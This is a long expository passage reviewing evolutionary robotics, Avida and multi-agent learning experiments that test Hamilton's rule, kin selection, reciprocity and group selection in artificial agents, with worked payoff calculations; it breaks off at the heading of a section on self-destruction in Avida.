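Each group consisted of eight simulated copies of Alice, a real two-wheeled robot 4 cm tall. They moved around a 50 cm square arena that also contained eight food items. One wall was white and the other three were black, and a robot collected an item by pushing it to the white wall. Its sensors detected food, other robots and wall colour. A small neural network converted the sensor readings into three outputs. Two set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared an item it had just delivered.

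A robot that kept an item earned a reward *c*. If it shared the item, it earned nothing, and the seven other robots split a reward *b* equally. Because the sharer received none of *b*, sharing was not "weak altruism", in which a helper profits from what it gives to its group. The robots couldn't share in exchange for later help, because their networks had no memory. They also couldn't favour their relatives, because all the robots looked the same and started from random positions.

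The genome was a list of 33 numbers, each setting the strength of one connection in the network. These numbers were random in the first generation, so the robots drove aimlessly and shared about half of what they happened to deliver. Each group foraged ten times for 60 seconds. Software then drew the genomes for the next generation from the whole population, with probabilities proportional to the robots' scores. It also mutated genomes and occasionally exchanged genes between two of them.

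Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The lowest ratio was 0.01 rather than zero, because at zero unrelated robots would have gained nothing by keeping food, and selection would not have favoured foraging. The researchers couldn't put real robots through this many generations, but in earlier work they had loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved much as they had in simulation.

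### Setting relatedness with clones

Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. They drew each group's founding genomes at random, so the founders were no more alike than any two robots in the population, and then filled the group with copies of these genomes. Eight copies of one genome gave a relatedness of 1, and eight different genomes gave 0. For intermediate values, they mixed two or three genomes in unequal numbers.

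In such a group of eight robots, there are 8 × 7 = 56 possible pairs of actor and recipient. The group's relatedness is roughly the share of these pairs in which both robots have the same genome.

| Copies of each genome | Pairs with the same genome | Share of the 56 pairs | Relatedness given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0.75 | 0.7492 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 0.536 | 0.5357 |
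| 3, 3 and 2 | 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 | 0.25 | 0.2468 |

Relatedness is slightly lower than the share of groupmate pairs that are clones because it is measured relative to the chance that a random member of the population is a clone. In the 7:1 case that chance is about 0.3 per cent, which lowers relatedness from 0.75 to 0.7492.

Relatedness in a 7:1 group is an average over seven clones and one unrelated robot. Suppose that an item is worth 1 to a robot that keeps it and 4 to the rest of the group if the robot shares it. When one of the clones shares an item, it loses 1, but its six copies receive six-sevenths of the 4 units, or 3.43, so its genome gains 2.43. When the unrelated robot shares an item, its genome loses 1. The average gain over all eight robots is 2, as Hamilton's rule predicts: *rb* − *c* = 0.75 × 4 − 1 = 2. The robots could not detect whether they were among the clones, and a genome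 that had one robot in a group in one generation might have seven in the next, so selection acted on the average.

### What evolved

Sharing evolved where Hamilton's rule predicted it. When the cost was only 0.01 of the benefit, robots shared nearly all their food at every positive level of relatedness and almost none when they were unrelated. At higher ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), sharing rose steeply once relatedness passed the ratio. Where relatedness was below it, including among unrelated robots, sharing fell from about one half at the start to near zero.

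Where relatedness equalled *c*/*b*, a robot's genome did equally well whether the robot shared or not. The average level of sharing did not differ significantly from one half, but individual populations drifted in different directions. Waibel and colleagues measured this spread as the variance between populations divided by the largest variance possible at that average, so 0 means all populations ended with the same level of sharing and 1 means each ended with either total sharing or none. The spread was 0.204 where relatedness equalled *c*/*b*, compared with 0.018 where it was higher and 0.015 where it was lower.

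These evenly balanced treatments serve as a partial neutral control, because selection still acted on foraging but not on sharing. Any mutation bias in the copying process should therefore have made sharing rise or fall steadily. Average sharing did not change, so mutation bias does not explain why sharing became nearly universal in other treatments. Instead, mutation seems to have kept a few sharers in selfish populations and a few selfish robots in sharing ones. These minorities were smaller the further relatedness was from *c*/*b*, as expected if selection was removing them faster.

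### Why the prediction was so clean

The experiment stayed close to the algebra partly because its payoffs were additive by design. A shared item was always worth *b*/7 to each groupmate, regardless of whether that groupmate also shared or how much it had already received.

Waibel and colleagues also formed new groups in every generation. Cloning restored the same relatedness each time, however common sharing had become, so the differences between groups did not disappear as they did in the example of two isolated groups. The robots also competed for reproduction across the whole population, so a sharer's clones did not crowd each other out as relatives do in Taylor's model.

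The experiment shows what happens when an experimenter sets how related the robots are. It did not test whether robots that bred near their parents would become related enough for altruism to spread.

The paper calls each robot's score its "inclusive fitness", but the score was the food the robot kept plus its portion of the food that others shared, which is neighbour-modulated fitness. The label doesn't affect the result, because the software never counted the same gift twice.

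### The case from complicated genetics

Waibel and colleagues knew that their payoffs were additive, but argued that the result was still informative because derivations of Hamilton's rule often assume that genes have small effects and do not interact, and neither was true of their robots. To show this, they took 4,000 robots from the last generation of each of two treatments, mutated one gene in each robot and compared its behaviour before and after the mutation in 100 trials.

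Many mutations changed more than one behaviour. In the treatment with a relatedness of 0.25 and a cost of 0.75 of the benefit, 140 mutations significantly changed how much a robot shared, and 54 of these also changed how well it foraged. With the two values swapped, the numbers were 432 and 189. Mutations that changed both behaviours made up only 1.4 and 4.9 per cent of all the mutants they could test, but about 40 per cent of those whose sharing changed. Genes also interacted. In over 58 per cent of cases in both treatments, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot carried another. And effects were often large, with at least 40 per cent of mutations changing foraging performance by more than a quarter. (Some of these large changes may be noise. In the second treatment 1,776 mutations passed that mark, but only 565 changed foraging significantly.)

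Complicated genetics could not have changed the value of sharing. A robot that shared an item lost *c* and gave the others *b* however its network worked, and with additive payoffs the derivation doesn't need effects to be small. The genetics could, however, have prevented the population from evolving in the predicted direction. If a mutation improves a robot's foraging and also makes it share more, the mutation may spread even where sharing itself is disadvantageous. Such side effects were common, yet over 500 generations they did not visibly shift the point at which altruism took over, which is a real finding about evolution in neural networks, where no single gene codes for altruism.

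The paper also suggests that interactions between genes are conceptually similar to non-additive payoffs, because both involve interacting genes, either within one genome or across the genomes of two robots. This comparison is not convincing, because an interaction within one genome changes how often a robot shares, while a non-additive payoff changes what a shared item is worth to the recipient. Only non-additive payoffs can make *rb* > *c* the wrong condition.

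### What it would take for Hamilton's rule to fail

A good test of Hamilton's rule is one that the rule could fail. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) argues that few published tests meet this standard. The rule cannot fail under the statistical definition, which takes *b* and *c* from a straight-line model fitted to the population.

Under the counterfactual definition it can, but only if the effects of helping depend on what the partner does. Van Veelen gives two games in which they do. The payoffs to the first player named are:

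| | Game with diminishing returns | Game with synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Helper with helper | 3 | 3 |
| Helper with non-helper | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Non-helper with helper | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Non-helper with non-helper | 2 | 2 |

In the game with diminishing returns, helping a non-helper costs 0.1 and gives the partner 2.9. When helpers are very rare and relatedness is 0.05, helpers decline, even though *rb* is 0.145, which exceeds the cost, and Hamilton's rule predicts that they will spread. A rare helper meets another helper 5 per cent of the time and averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1.9 = 1.955, less than the 2 that non-helpers get. The rule overestimates the value of help between relatives because a partner who is also helping gains only 1.1 from it.

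With synergy, the error is in the opposite direction. When helpers are rare, helping costs 1.9 and gives a non-helper 1.1, so the rule predicts that helping cannot spread at any relatedness. Yet at a relatedness of 0.8, a rare helper averages 2.42, and helping spreads. Once nearly everyone helps, the cost falls to 0.1 and the benefit rises to 2.9, which satisfies the rule again, so a study of only the settled population would not reveal the error.

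Van Veelen concludes that a meaningful test of the rule must examine behaviour whose effects may depend on what others do, using statistical models that can detect this dependence. It should also examine a population where a violation would be visible, either because the population is still changing or because returns diminish. He discusses a survey of 12 explicit tests, all of which estimated costs and benefits with linear models. Four reported violations, which he regards as spurious. One likely cause is that the researchers estimated relatedness from genes not involved in the behaviour. He considers an experiment on spore formation in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* the closest to a proper test. It fitted a curved relation between helpers and fitness, but he finds faults in it too.

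In the robot experiment, Waibel and colleagues fixed the benefit *b* and the cost *c* before evolution began, and they followed populations that were still changing. Their result was a forecast, so Allen's objection to the regression method does not apply to it. But the payoffs were additive, so the experiment could not have shown Hamilton's rule to be wrong. The fixed payoffs also let Waibel and colleagues set the costs and benefits exactly, which they count as a strength of the study.

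A small change to the scoring could allow a stricter test with the same robots. For example, the second item a robot receives in a trial could be worth less than the first. The rule *rb* > *c* would then give a different prediction from a rule with an extra term, and 500 generations of evolution could show which was right.

Nowak, the critic of inclusive fitness theory, objected that the study does not show whether Hamilton's rule predicts correctly in actual biological systems, as MIT Technology Review reported. This is a fair point about bees, but it has much less force when the question is about artificial agents, because the robots are themselves artificial agents. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) also defends such models for biology, arguing that a model can be useful for testing hypotheses even if it is abstract and represents no particular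 species. Winfield credits the numerical confirmation of Hamilton's rule to the same team's earlier token-pushing robots, but it came from the food-sharing experiment.

### Reciprocity among unrelated robots

Sharing was easy to evolve in one sense, since a single network output switched it on or off. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, studied help that a robot had to give by controlling its wheels. They also asked whether unrelated robots would evolve to help partners that had helped them. Game theory suggests that reciprocity should evolve readily, but biologists have found few clear cases outside humans.

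The robots foraged in pairs, and each robot's fitness was the amount of food it gathered. From time to time a robot became stuck and changed colour from green to blue. It could free itself, but so slowly that without help it spent about half its time stuck. If its partner came within a centimetre and stayed there, it got free five times faster, but the partner lost foraging time.

In the first experiment the robots had no memory. André and Nolfi ran twenty populations of 100 robots, ten in which each robot was paired with a clone and ten in which it was paired with a random member of the population. After 500 generations, the best robots from the clone populations had a helping rate of 0.151, against 0.039 when the partner was invisible and they could help only by accident. The best robots from the unrelated populations had a rate of 0.006, below their accidental rate of 0.042, so they were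 avoiding stuck partners. Kinship therefore had the same effect as in the food-sharing experiment, even though helping had to evolve from steering and stopping.

André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an extra input, a "memory" neuron that held the fraction of past occasions on which the partner had come to help. Each robot kept the same partner throughout a trial, so it did not need to tell partners apart. Ten populations evolved for 2,000 generations. The robots became good foragers, but they helped no more than robots without memory, and the help they had received made no difference to how much they gave.

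### Ruling out two simple explanations

To check whether the network was capable of reciprocity, André and Nolfi bred for it directly. They fixed the memory neuron at its highest or lowest value, then raised a robot's fitness if it helped when the value was high and lowered its fitness if it helped when the value was low. After 1,500 generations they had a robot that helped only when its memory showed a helpful partner, which they named Reciprocator.

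Another possibility is that reciprocity gave no advantage in this environment. The researchers bred two more types for comparison, a Selfish robot that almost never helped and a Helper that always did, and measured how much food each type gathered with each kind of partner.

| | Selfish partner | Helper partner | Reciprocator partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
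| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

The Helper is clearly altruistic when its partner is Selfish. It gathers 132 items instead of the 152 it would gather if it were also Selfish, and it raises its partner's total from 152 to 205.

Reciprocity is different because its lifetime effect on a robot depends on the partner. With a Reciprocator as its partner, a robot gathers 173 items if it reciprocates and 160 if it is selfish. Each rescue takes time, but the reciprocating robot is 13 items ahead by the end of the trial, when selection acts, so it is not an altruist. A Reciprocator ends up worse off only when its partner is Selfish. It then gathers 147 items instead of 152 while its partner gains 8, so it is an altruist by the lifetime definition, but only because its help was not returned.

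A Reciprocator thus gains 13 items when paired with its own kind and loses 5 when paired with a Selfish robot. If pairs form at random, selection favours Reciprocators once they make up a little over 27 per cent of the population and removes them below that share. In a simulated population of 10,000 where one mutation could turn any of the three types into any other, most robots ended up as Reciprocators. A population of 100 alternated between selfishness and reciprocity. André and Nolfi also added Reciprocators to populations of evolving robots, about one per generation, and reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. Both simple explanations therefore fail, since the robots could reciprocate and reciprocity was advantageous once enough of them did it.

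### Too many mutations before any of them pays

André and Nolfi explained this result by examining the robots that helped a little. Nearly all the evolved robots were selfish. A few helped more when their memory indicated that their partner was helpful, which might have been a first step towards reciprocity, but they gathered relatively little food. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to forage. Others collided with their partners and couldn't separate, or helped inefficiently. The bred Reciprocator had none of these faults, because artificial selection had rewarded each improvement in its helping.

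To estimate the genetic distance between the Selfish robot and reciprocators, the researchers bred robots for both efficient reciprocation and similarity to the Selfish robot. This produced 62 reciprocating genomes, which differed from the Selfish genome at 25 positions on average and at 15 in the closest case. Each new genome carried about 15 random mutations, but the chance that these would be the right 15 was negligible. Fifteen is only the shortest distance the search found, so a closer reciprocator may exist.

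Selection can build a behaviour that takes many mutations if each one brings some benefit. A robot that forages slightly better than its rivals leaves more copies, so foraging improves gradually. Conditional helping brings no benefit while almost every other robot is selfish, because there is nobody to return the favour, so selection removes a crude first version before later mutations can improve it. Among clones, a mutation that makes one robot slightly more helpful makes the others slightly more helpful too, so even the first mutation can bring a benefit. Game theory models tend to leave out the problem with conditional helping because they treat reciprocity as a single strategy that one mutation can produce.

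Relatedness would help with part of this, but only once a Reciprocator exists. With the payoffs in the table, a rare Reciprocator does better than Selfish robots if about one in five of its partners is also a Reciprocator, since 0.2 × 173 + 0.8 × 147 = 152.2. Hamilton's rule, with the counterfactual cost of 5 and benefit of 8, would require a relatedness above 0.625. The threshold from the payoffs is lower because two Reciprocators together gain far more than the sum of their separate contributions, as in van Veelen's game with synergy.

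André and Nolfi tried two ways of getting populations past the first steps towards reciprocity. They started ten populations with Helpers, hoping that unconditional help would become conditional once partners were unrelated, but selection removed the helping first. They also let ten populations evolve for 1,000 generations in which a robot's partner was a clone half the time, then for 1,000 with unrelated partners. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton had suggested that when only some partners are kin, a partner's helpfulness might indicate kinship, so selection might favour individuals that helped only helpful partners. The second approach also failed, because robots within a population did not stay different enough in how much they helped for helpfulness to indicate kinship.

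André and Nolfi do not claim that reciprocity can never evolve, since it has done so in humans and some other animals. André had proposed elsewhere that it could begin where some cooperation already exists for selfish reasons or through kinship, and where helping is more beneficial when others help as well. Agents would then benefit from adjusting their help to their partner's from the start, and selection could gradually improve the adjustment. They left that scenario for later simulations. The obstacle they found applies to controllers that change by small random mutations, and would largely disappear if one edit to an agent's instructions could produce a competent reciprocator.

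## Experiments that change whose success counts as fitness

In the robot experiments on food sharing and reciprocity, software scored each robot separately. If an experimenter instead scores whole teams and copies the members of the best ones, a different behaviour may spread even though the robots and the task stay the same. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) tested this before the same group ran the food-sharing experiment. It varied whether the robots in a team were clones or unrelated, and whether software selected individuals or teams.

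### The conflict between large and small tokens

Their main task was the token pushing that Floreano and Keller later summarised. A small token earns 1 point for the robot that pushes it, while a large one earns 1 point for each of the ten robots. A large token is therefore worth ten times as much to the team, but it is harder to move and earns each robot that pushes it no more than a small token would.

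Suppose that two robots in a group of ten need a minute to bring in a large token, which earns all ten robots 1 point each. In that minute, either robot could instead deliver two small tokens and earn 1 point for each. If one leaves to do this, the large token stays where it is, so the robot that left earns 2 points instead of 1 and the other nine lose 1 point each. A robot that stays gives up 1 point, and the others gain 9 in total. If software selects individuals, Hamilton's rule predicts that clones will stay, because *rb* is 1 × 9, which is more than the 1 point given up, and that unrelated robots will leave, because *rb* is zero.

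If software selects teams, staying is no longer a sacrifice, because the team earns 10 points if the robot stays and only 2 if it leaves.

| | Software selects individuals | Software selects teams |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Staying is altruism, and selection favours it | Staying is mutual benefit |
| Unrelated robots | Staying is altruism, and selection removes it | Staying is mutual benefit |

### What the robots pushed

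Waibel and colleagues evolved populations of 100 teams for 300 generations, with 20 runs for each combination of team type, selection method and task. A genome's or team's chance of selection was proportional to its score. To make a team of clones, the software combined two selected genomes, mutated the result and gave it to all ten robots. In mixed teams, each robot got its own new genome. When selection acted on whole mixed teams, the software picked two teams by their total scores and drew one random member from each as a parent.

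The researchers then tested the best team from each run 1,000 times.

| Task | Tokens in the arena | Best teams | Worst teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | Unrelated robots, selected as individuals | Unrelated robots, selected as teams |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | Clones, with either kind of selection | Unrelated robots, with either kind of selection |
| Altruistic foraging | 6 small and 4 large | Clones, with either kind of selection | Unrelated robots, with either kind of selection |

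In the cooperative task, the best scores among clones were up to 70 per cent higher than those among unrelated robots. In the altruistic task, the robots chose tokens as predicted. Unrelated robots selected as individuals brought in a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, and the other three kinds of team did the opposite.

One of those three conditions used unrelated robots selected as teams. Floreano and Keller omit this condition from their summary of the token experiment and conclude that altruism evolved only among relatives. Their conclusion still holds, because pushing a large token under team selection doesn't reduce the number of copies a robot leaves, so it isn't altruism.

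Selecting mixed teams by their total scores was inefficient, though, because good robots in bad teams left few copies and bad robots in good teams left many. If ten robots contribute independently and vary equally, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation in team scores. In the altruistic task, these teams pushed mostly large tokens but scored no better than the individually selected robots that pushed mostly small ones.

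In teams of clones, the level of selection made no significant difference in any task. When selection is proportional to score, a team's chance of being selected is the sum of its members' chances. The members all carry the same genome, so that genome has the same chance at either level. The level also made no significant difference when only the top 30 per cent were copied.

The comparison between clones and mixed teams was uneven at first, because a population of mixed teams contained 1,000 different genomes and a population of clone teams only 100. When the researchers made the numbers equal, the mixed teams lost their advantage in individual foraging. The clones kept their lead in both tasks with large tokens, even when each large token gave 5 points to each of its two pushers instead of 1 point to everyone, so some of their lead has nothing to do with altruism. Waibel and colleagues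 suggest that clones have an easier problem because they need to coordinate with only one kind of partner.

### Changing the score halfway

Another experiment avoids this problem because it changed only the scoring rule. Unrelated robots, selected as individuals, first evolved for 300 generations under a rule that gave 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed in a large token. They brought in a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Waibel and colleagues then changed the rule to give all ten robots 1 point each for a large token. The token was still worth 10 points in total, but by generation 500 the robots were bringing in a larger share of the small tokens, and team scores had fallen significantly. Some robots still pushed large tokens because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

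Pushing a large token became altruistic only after the switch, because until then it had brought a robot more reward than any other task. Selection then reduced this behaviour, even though the average score fell.

Floreano and Keller describe a similar result for robots that could use light to signal where food was. Signalling put a robot at a disadvantage because it attracted competitors. It evolved readily among related robots but never among unrelated ones selected as individuals.

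Based on their results, Waibel and colleagues recommend mixed teams and individual selection for tasks that need no cooperation. For tasks that need cooperation, or might need it, they recommend teams of clones, with many teams in the population to keep enough genetic variety. They advise against team-level selection for mixed teams. These guidelines don't cover tasks where robots benefit from specialising. The study also didn't test partly related teams, but the later food-sharing experiment did.

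### Groups of programs that elect a leader

Selection can also act on groups of self-copying programs. In *Using Group Selection to Evolve Leadership in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, Knoester, McKinley and Ofria (2007) tried this in the Avida system. They used group selection as an engineering method and took no position in the dispute over its role in biology.

The task was leader election, a standard problem in distributed computing. A set of machines must agree on one of their number as leader, and choose another if that one fails. Knoester and colleagues divided the population into 100 groups of 25 programs. Each program had an identity number and could store the number of the program it supported. The groups competed at regular intervals, and software filled each place with a copy of an entire group, chosen with a probability proportional to its score:

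(25*L* + *C*)²

Here *L* is the number of leaders the group has elected since the last competition, and *C* is the largest number of programs that support the same leader. To elect a leader, at least 95 per cent of the group, or 24 of the 25 programs, had to agree. The software then changed the leader's number, so the group had to start again. A group in which 10 programs agreed would score 100 if it had elected no leaders, but 3,600 if it had elected two.

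Team scoring was not enough to solve the task. In a first set of runs, the groups did not compete, and programs earned individual rewards for sending their own number or the highest number they had received. About 90% of messages carried the sender's own number. With competition between groups, up to 20 of the 25 programs agreed in the average run, too few for an election. Neither removing the individual rewards nor letting every program read every other program's number led to elections.

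The average run produced elections only after the researchers added an instruction that let a program search its neighbours' code for a particular marker. Groups then elected an average of just under three leaders between competitions, and the best group elected nine. The best group's members all searched for the same marker and supported the program that carried it. This method, which the researchers had not specified, worked whenever exactly one program carried the marker.

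Supporting another program was cooperation but not clearly altruism, because the supporting program did not have to give up any copies to do it. The experiment shows that scoring a group for an outcome has little effect if its members lack the means to achieve it.

### Badly paid work and slower copying

In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) put individual Avida programs and their groups under conflicting selection pressures. Each program could earn a reward for one of five logic tasks. The two simplest tasks doubled its running speed, two others tripled it and the hardest quadrupled it. Faster programs copy themselves more often, so performing the most rewarded task gave a program an advantage within its group of up to 25. But groups also competed in tournaments of five, and the group that performed the largest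 number of different tasks won. A copy of the winning group then replaced another group.

The researchers ran 30 populations with each combination of these pressures. They removed the pressure within groups by rewarding all tasks equally, and the pressure between groups by choosing tournament winners at random.

| Selection pressure | Average number of different tasks per group |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.89 |
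| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |

The populations with neither pressure are close to a neutral control for task variety, although programs that performed at least one task still had an advantage over those that performed none. These populations show that mutation and chance did not produce the division of labour.

The two pressures in this experiment were only partly opposed, because even the least-rewarded task made a program faster than doing nothing. Goldsby and colleagues therefore ran a harsher version, in which performing a task cut a program's speed to between a quarter and three-quarters of normal. Groups still performed 3.66 tasks on average. This is stronger evidence than the original result, because every program that performed a task copied itself more slowly within its group than if it had stayed idle.

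Migration reduced the average number of tasks more than any other change tested. When 5 per cent of new programs moved to another group, the average fell from 4.51 to 2.99, and with 20 per cent it fell to 2.05. Making the tournaments five times rarer reduced it only to 3.85. Migration makes groups more alike and lowers relatedness within them.

Groups founded by a single program should have the most closely related members, but they averaged only 3.02 tasks. Goldsby and colleagues suggest that random sampling sometimes picked an inferior founder. With five founders, the average was back to 4.43.

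### Restraint in mixed groups

The populations with both pressures arrived at two different solutions. In 18 of the 30, the programs in a group were close relatives, differing on average by about four instructions, in genomes that had started with 100. In another 11 they differed by about 33, which means that separate lineages were living together. (One population was an extreme outlier.)

Closely related programs divided the work by passing on a stored number, which a new program used to determine its role. When Goldsby and colleagues disabled the instruction that read this number, the average number of tasks across the groups they tested fell from 4.5 to 3.2. Disabling messages between programs had almost no effect.

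Mixed groups had an additional problem because each lineage performed only some of the tasks. A lineage with better-rewarded tasks ran faster, so it could crowd out the others and leave the group with too few tasks to win. The faster lineages evolved to use more processor steps for each copy, which reduced their advantage, and the researchers found this tendency in every group they examined. For example, a program that runs at four times normal speed and needs 800 steps per copy reproduces as often as one that runs at twice normal speed and needs 400.

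To test whether competition between groups maintained this restraint, the researchers let the programs evolve without that competition for 10,000 time units. Over 85 per cent of the programs then had a higher ratio of speed to steps per copy, so the restraint had begun to weaken.

Whether restraint counts as altruism depends on the period over which copies are counted. Between two tournaments, a restrained program leaves fewer copies than it could. But when its group wins, the software copies the program along with the rest of the group, which may more than make up for the loss. A mutant that reproduced faster would gain at first, then lose its descendants when its group lost. Over several tournaments, a restrained program may therefore leave more copies than a faster one, in which case its restraint is not altruism.

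### Does team scoring build in the answer?

One objection to treating these experiments as evidence for altruism is that it is unsurprising that teams cooperate when an experimenter copies the ones that cooperate best. This objection is largely right. Under team scoring, an act that helps the team can increase the helper's own number of copies, so its spread doesn't show that selection favours sacrifice. The objection is strongest against the leader-election experiment, where the score directly measured the desired result.

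It does not apply to the clones that Waibel and colleagues selected as individuals. The software never added up those teams' scores, yet the robots pushed the tokens that raised their teammates' scores. The experimenters had built in the relatedness by filling each team with clones. The experiment therefore shows that selection favours altruism in such teams, but not that a population would form them by itself.

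Another problem with the objection is that the score did not fully determine what evolved. Goldsby and colleagues' group score counted the different tasks a group performed and ignored how fast programs copied themselves, but restraint still evolved. Team scoring also often failed to produce the behaviour it rewarded, as in most versions of leader election. A team score determines which behaviour selection favours, but the population may still lack the variation or the means to produce it.

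### Evolving what agents find rewarding

Unlike robots and Avida programs, which inherit their behaviour, many AI agents learn theirs from reward, so selection can act on what they find rewarding. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this at DeepMind with small neural networks that learned two simple games.

Five agents played at a time, and each apple they collected was worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earned no points. In Harvest, apples grew back more slowly when fewer were left nearby, and not at all once a patch was bare. In both games, an agent did best by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

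Each agent learned from the points it earned plus an internal reward, which a separate "reward network" calculated from the recent earnings of all five players. An agent could therefore be rewarded when others did well. Learning adjusted the agents' behaviour during play, while evolution slowly changed the reward networks. Fitness depended only on points from the game, not on the internal reward.

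Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing who played together. Random matching drew five agents from a population of 50. Assortative matching ranked the agents by how much they had recently cooperated and grouped those with similar ranks. They also compared two kinds of reward network. An individual network belonged to one agent and evolved according to that agent's points. A shared network served all five players in a game and evolved according to their combined points, while the networks that controlled behaviour still evolved according to individual points.

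| Matching | Reward network | Combined points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | Individual | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | No better than with random matching |
| Assortative | Individual | Very high in both games |
| Random | Shared | About as high as with assortative matching and individual networks |

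Individual networks under random matching mostly evolved to be selfish, as theory predicts for random pairing. Assortative matching without a reward network did not help either, probably because agents rewarded only for their own apples unlearn any tendency to clean.

The shared network's success is harder to interpret because two things changed at once. All five players had the same reward network, which made them clones for that trait, and evolution scored the network by the group's total. In the token experiment, clones did equally well whether software selected individuals or teams. Sharing a network may therefore have mattered more than scoring by group, but Wang and colleagues did not test the two separately.

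Both successful methods also relied on information that agents may not have in other settings. The reward networks received every player's exact earnings, and assortative matching needed a reliable measure of cooperativeness. In Harvest, that measure was how far an agent's points fell below the average, so an agent that was simply bad at finding apples would have counted as cooperative.

### Rewards weighted by genetic similarity

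A designer can also write concern for others into the reward directly. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a string of artificial genes and calculate its reward as

*rᵢ*\* = *rᵢ* + Σ *h*(*i*, *j*) *rⱼ*

where *rᵢ* is the agent's own payoff, the sum covers all other agents *j*, and *h* is the fraction of positions at which two agents have the same gene. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 match at three positions out of four, so *h* is 0.75.

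Suppose that these two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. The payoffs are those of the donation game:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff from cooperating | 4 | −1 |
| Own payoff from defecting | 5 | 0 |
| Inclusive reward from cooperating | 4 + 0.75 × 4 = 7 | −1 + 0.75 × 5 = 2.75 |
| Inclusive reward from defecting | 5 + 0.75 × (−1) = 4.25 | 0 |

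With the inclusive reward, cooperating gives an agent 2.75 more than defecting (0.75 × 5 − 1), whatever its partner does. In general, cooperating gives a higher reward when *hb* is greater than *c*.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the formula on 64 learning agents, one for every possible string of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise each opponent but had no information about its genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity exceeded *c*/*b*, but all learned to defect without the inclusive reward. In a second experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart, and cooperation was more common when agents were connected mainly to others with the same genes.

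The researchers think these results match Hamilton's rule, but the first result follows almost directly from the reward formula. No agent reproduced, so there was no selection. The experiment shows that the agents learned to do what they were rewarded for.

Similarity also differs from relatedness, because two random agents in this population share about half their genes. Their *h* is therefore about 0.5, while their relatedness would be zero. An opponent with four matching genes out of six has a similarity of 0.67 but a relatedness of about 0.33. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the formula rewards helping this opponent, although Hamilton's rule would predict that such help declines.

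The formula also adds up whole payoffs, including help received, which is the double counting that Rubin warned about. This doesn't affect an agent's choice of action, because the help it receives in that round is the same whichever action it picks. But the same totals could give wrong results if someone used them to decide which agents to copy. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a simulated world in which agents reproduce and their genes mutate, where the double counting would matter.

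### Hamilton's rule as a design principle

Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, remove evolution from the rule altogether. They begin with the question of whether a robot should sometimes sacrifice itself, or take on a dangerous job, for the good of its team. Their controller lets a robot *i* make a move only if

*rᵢⱼBⱼ* ≥ *Cᵢ*

where *Cᵢ* is the progress the robot loses towards its own goal and *Bⱼ* is the progress that robot *j* gains. With several neighbours, the controller adds up the weighted benefits. The designer gives each robot's task an importance *w*, and "relatedness" is the ratio *wⱼ*/*wᵢ*.

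Unlike relatedness in biology, this ratio can exceed 1. In a simulation of eight robots, Butler and Egerstedt gave one robot an importance of a million, another a thousand and the other six 1. Each of those six therefore weighted the top robot's progress a million times as heavily as its own, while the top robot weighted theirs a millionth as heavily as its own. The other robots moved out of the top robot's way, even when this took them further from their own goals.

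Butler and Egerstedt prove that if all the robots follow the rule, and robots that affect each other always do so in both directions, gains elsewhere offset each robot's lost progress when both are weighted by importance. This guarantee is useful to an engineer, but it is not evidence about natural selection. The robots do not copy themselves, and they give way because the designer's weights require it.

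Selection could even undo such a design. Suppose software copied these robots according to how quickly each reached its own goal, with small random changes to their importance values. In mixed teams, a robot that overrated its own task would give way less often, arrive sooner and leave more copies. In teams of clones, all the robots would share that change and obstruct one another, so selection could remove it.

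## Self-sacrifice in self-replicating computer programs

Programs in Avida copy themselves, unlike Butler and Egerstedt's robots. Goldsby and colleagues copied whole groups of these programs, but experimenters can also leave all the copying to the programs. If self-destruction then becomes common, a team score cannot be the reason.

### How Avida works

An Avida world is a grid of cells, each with room for one program. A program's genome is a list of simple instructions (100 in the experiments on self-sacrifice), which a virtual processor runs in order. Some instructions do arithmetic, and some jump to another part of the list. A few together copy the program by reserving memory for a daughter program, writing the parent's instructions into it one by one and splitting it off. Copying errors occasionally replace one instruction with another. The daughter usually goes into a cell next to its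 parent, where it overwrites any program already there.

Avida gives each program processor time in proportion to its "metabolic rate". A program that gets five times as many steps as its neighbour makes five copies in the time its neighbour makes one, if both need the same number of steps per copy. Once the grid is full, every new copy deletes another program, so fast programs replace slow ones without anyone scoring them.

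*Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) calls Avida an instantiation of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation, because its populations actually have heredity, variation and differences in fitness. Avida experiments therefore let researchers directly observe selection among artificial agents.

### An instruction to self-destruct

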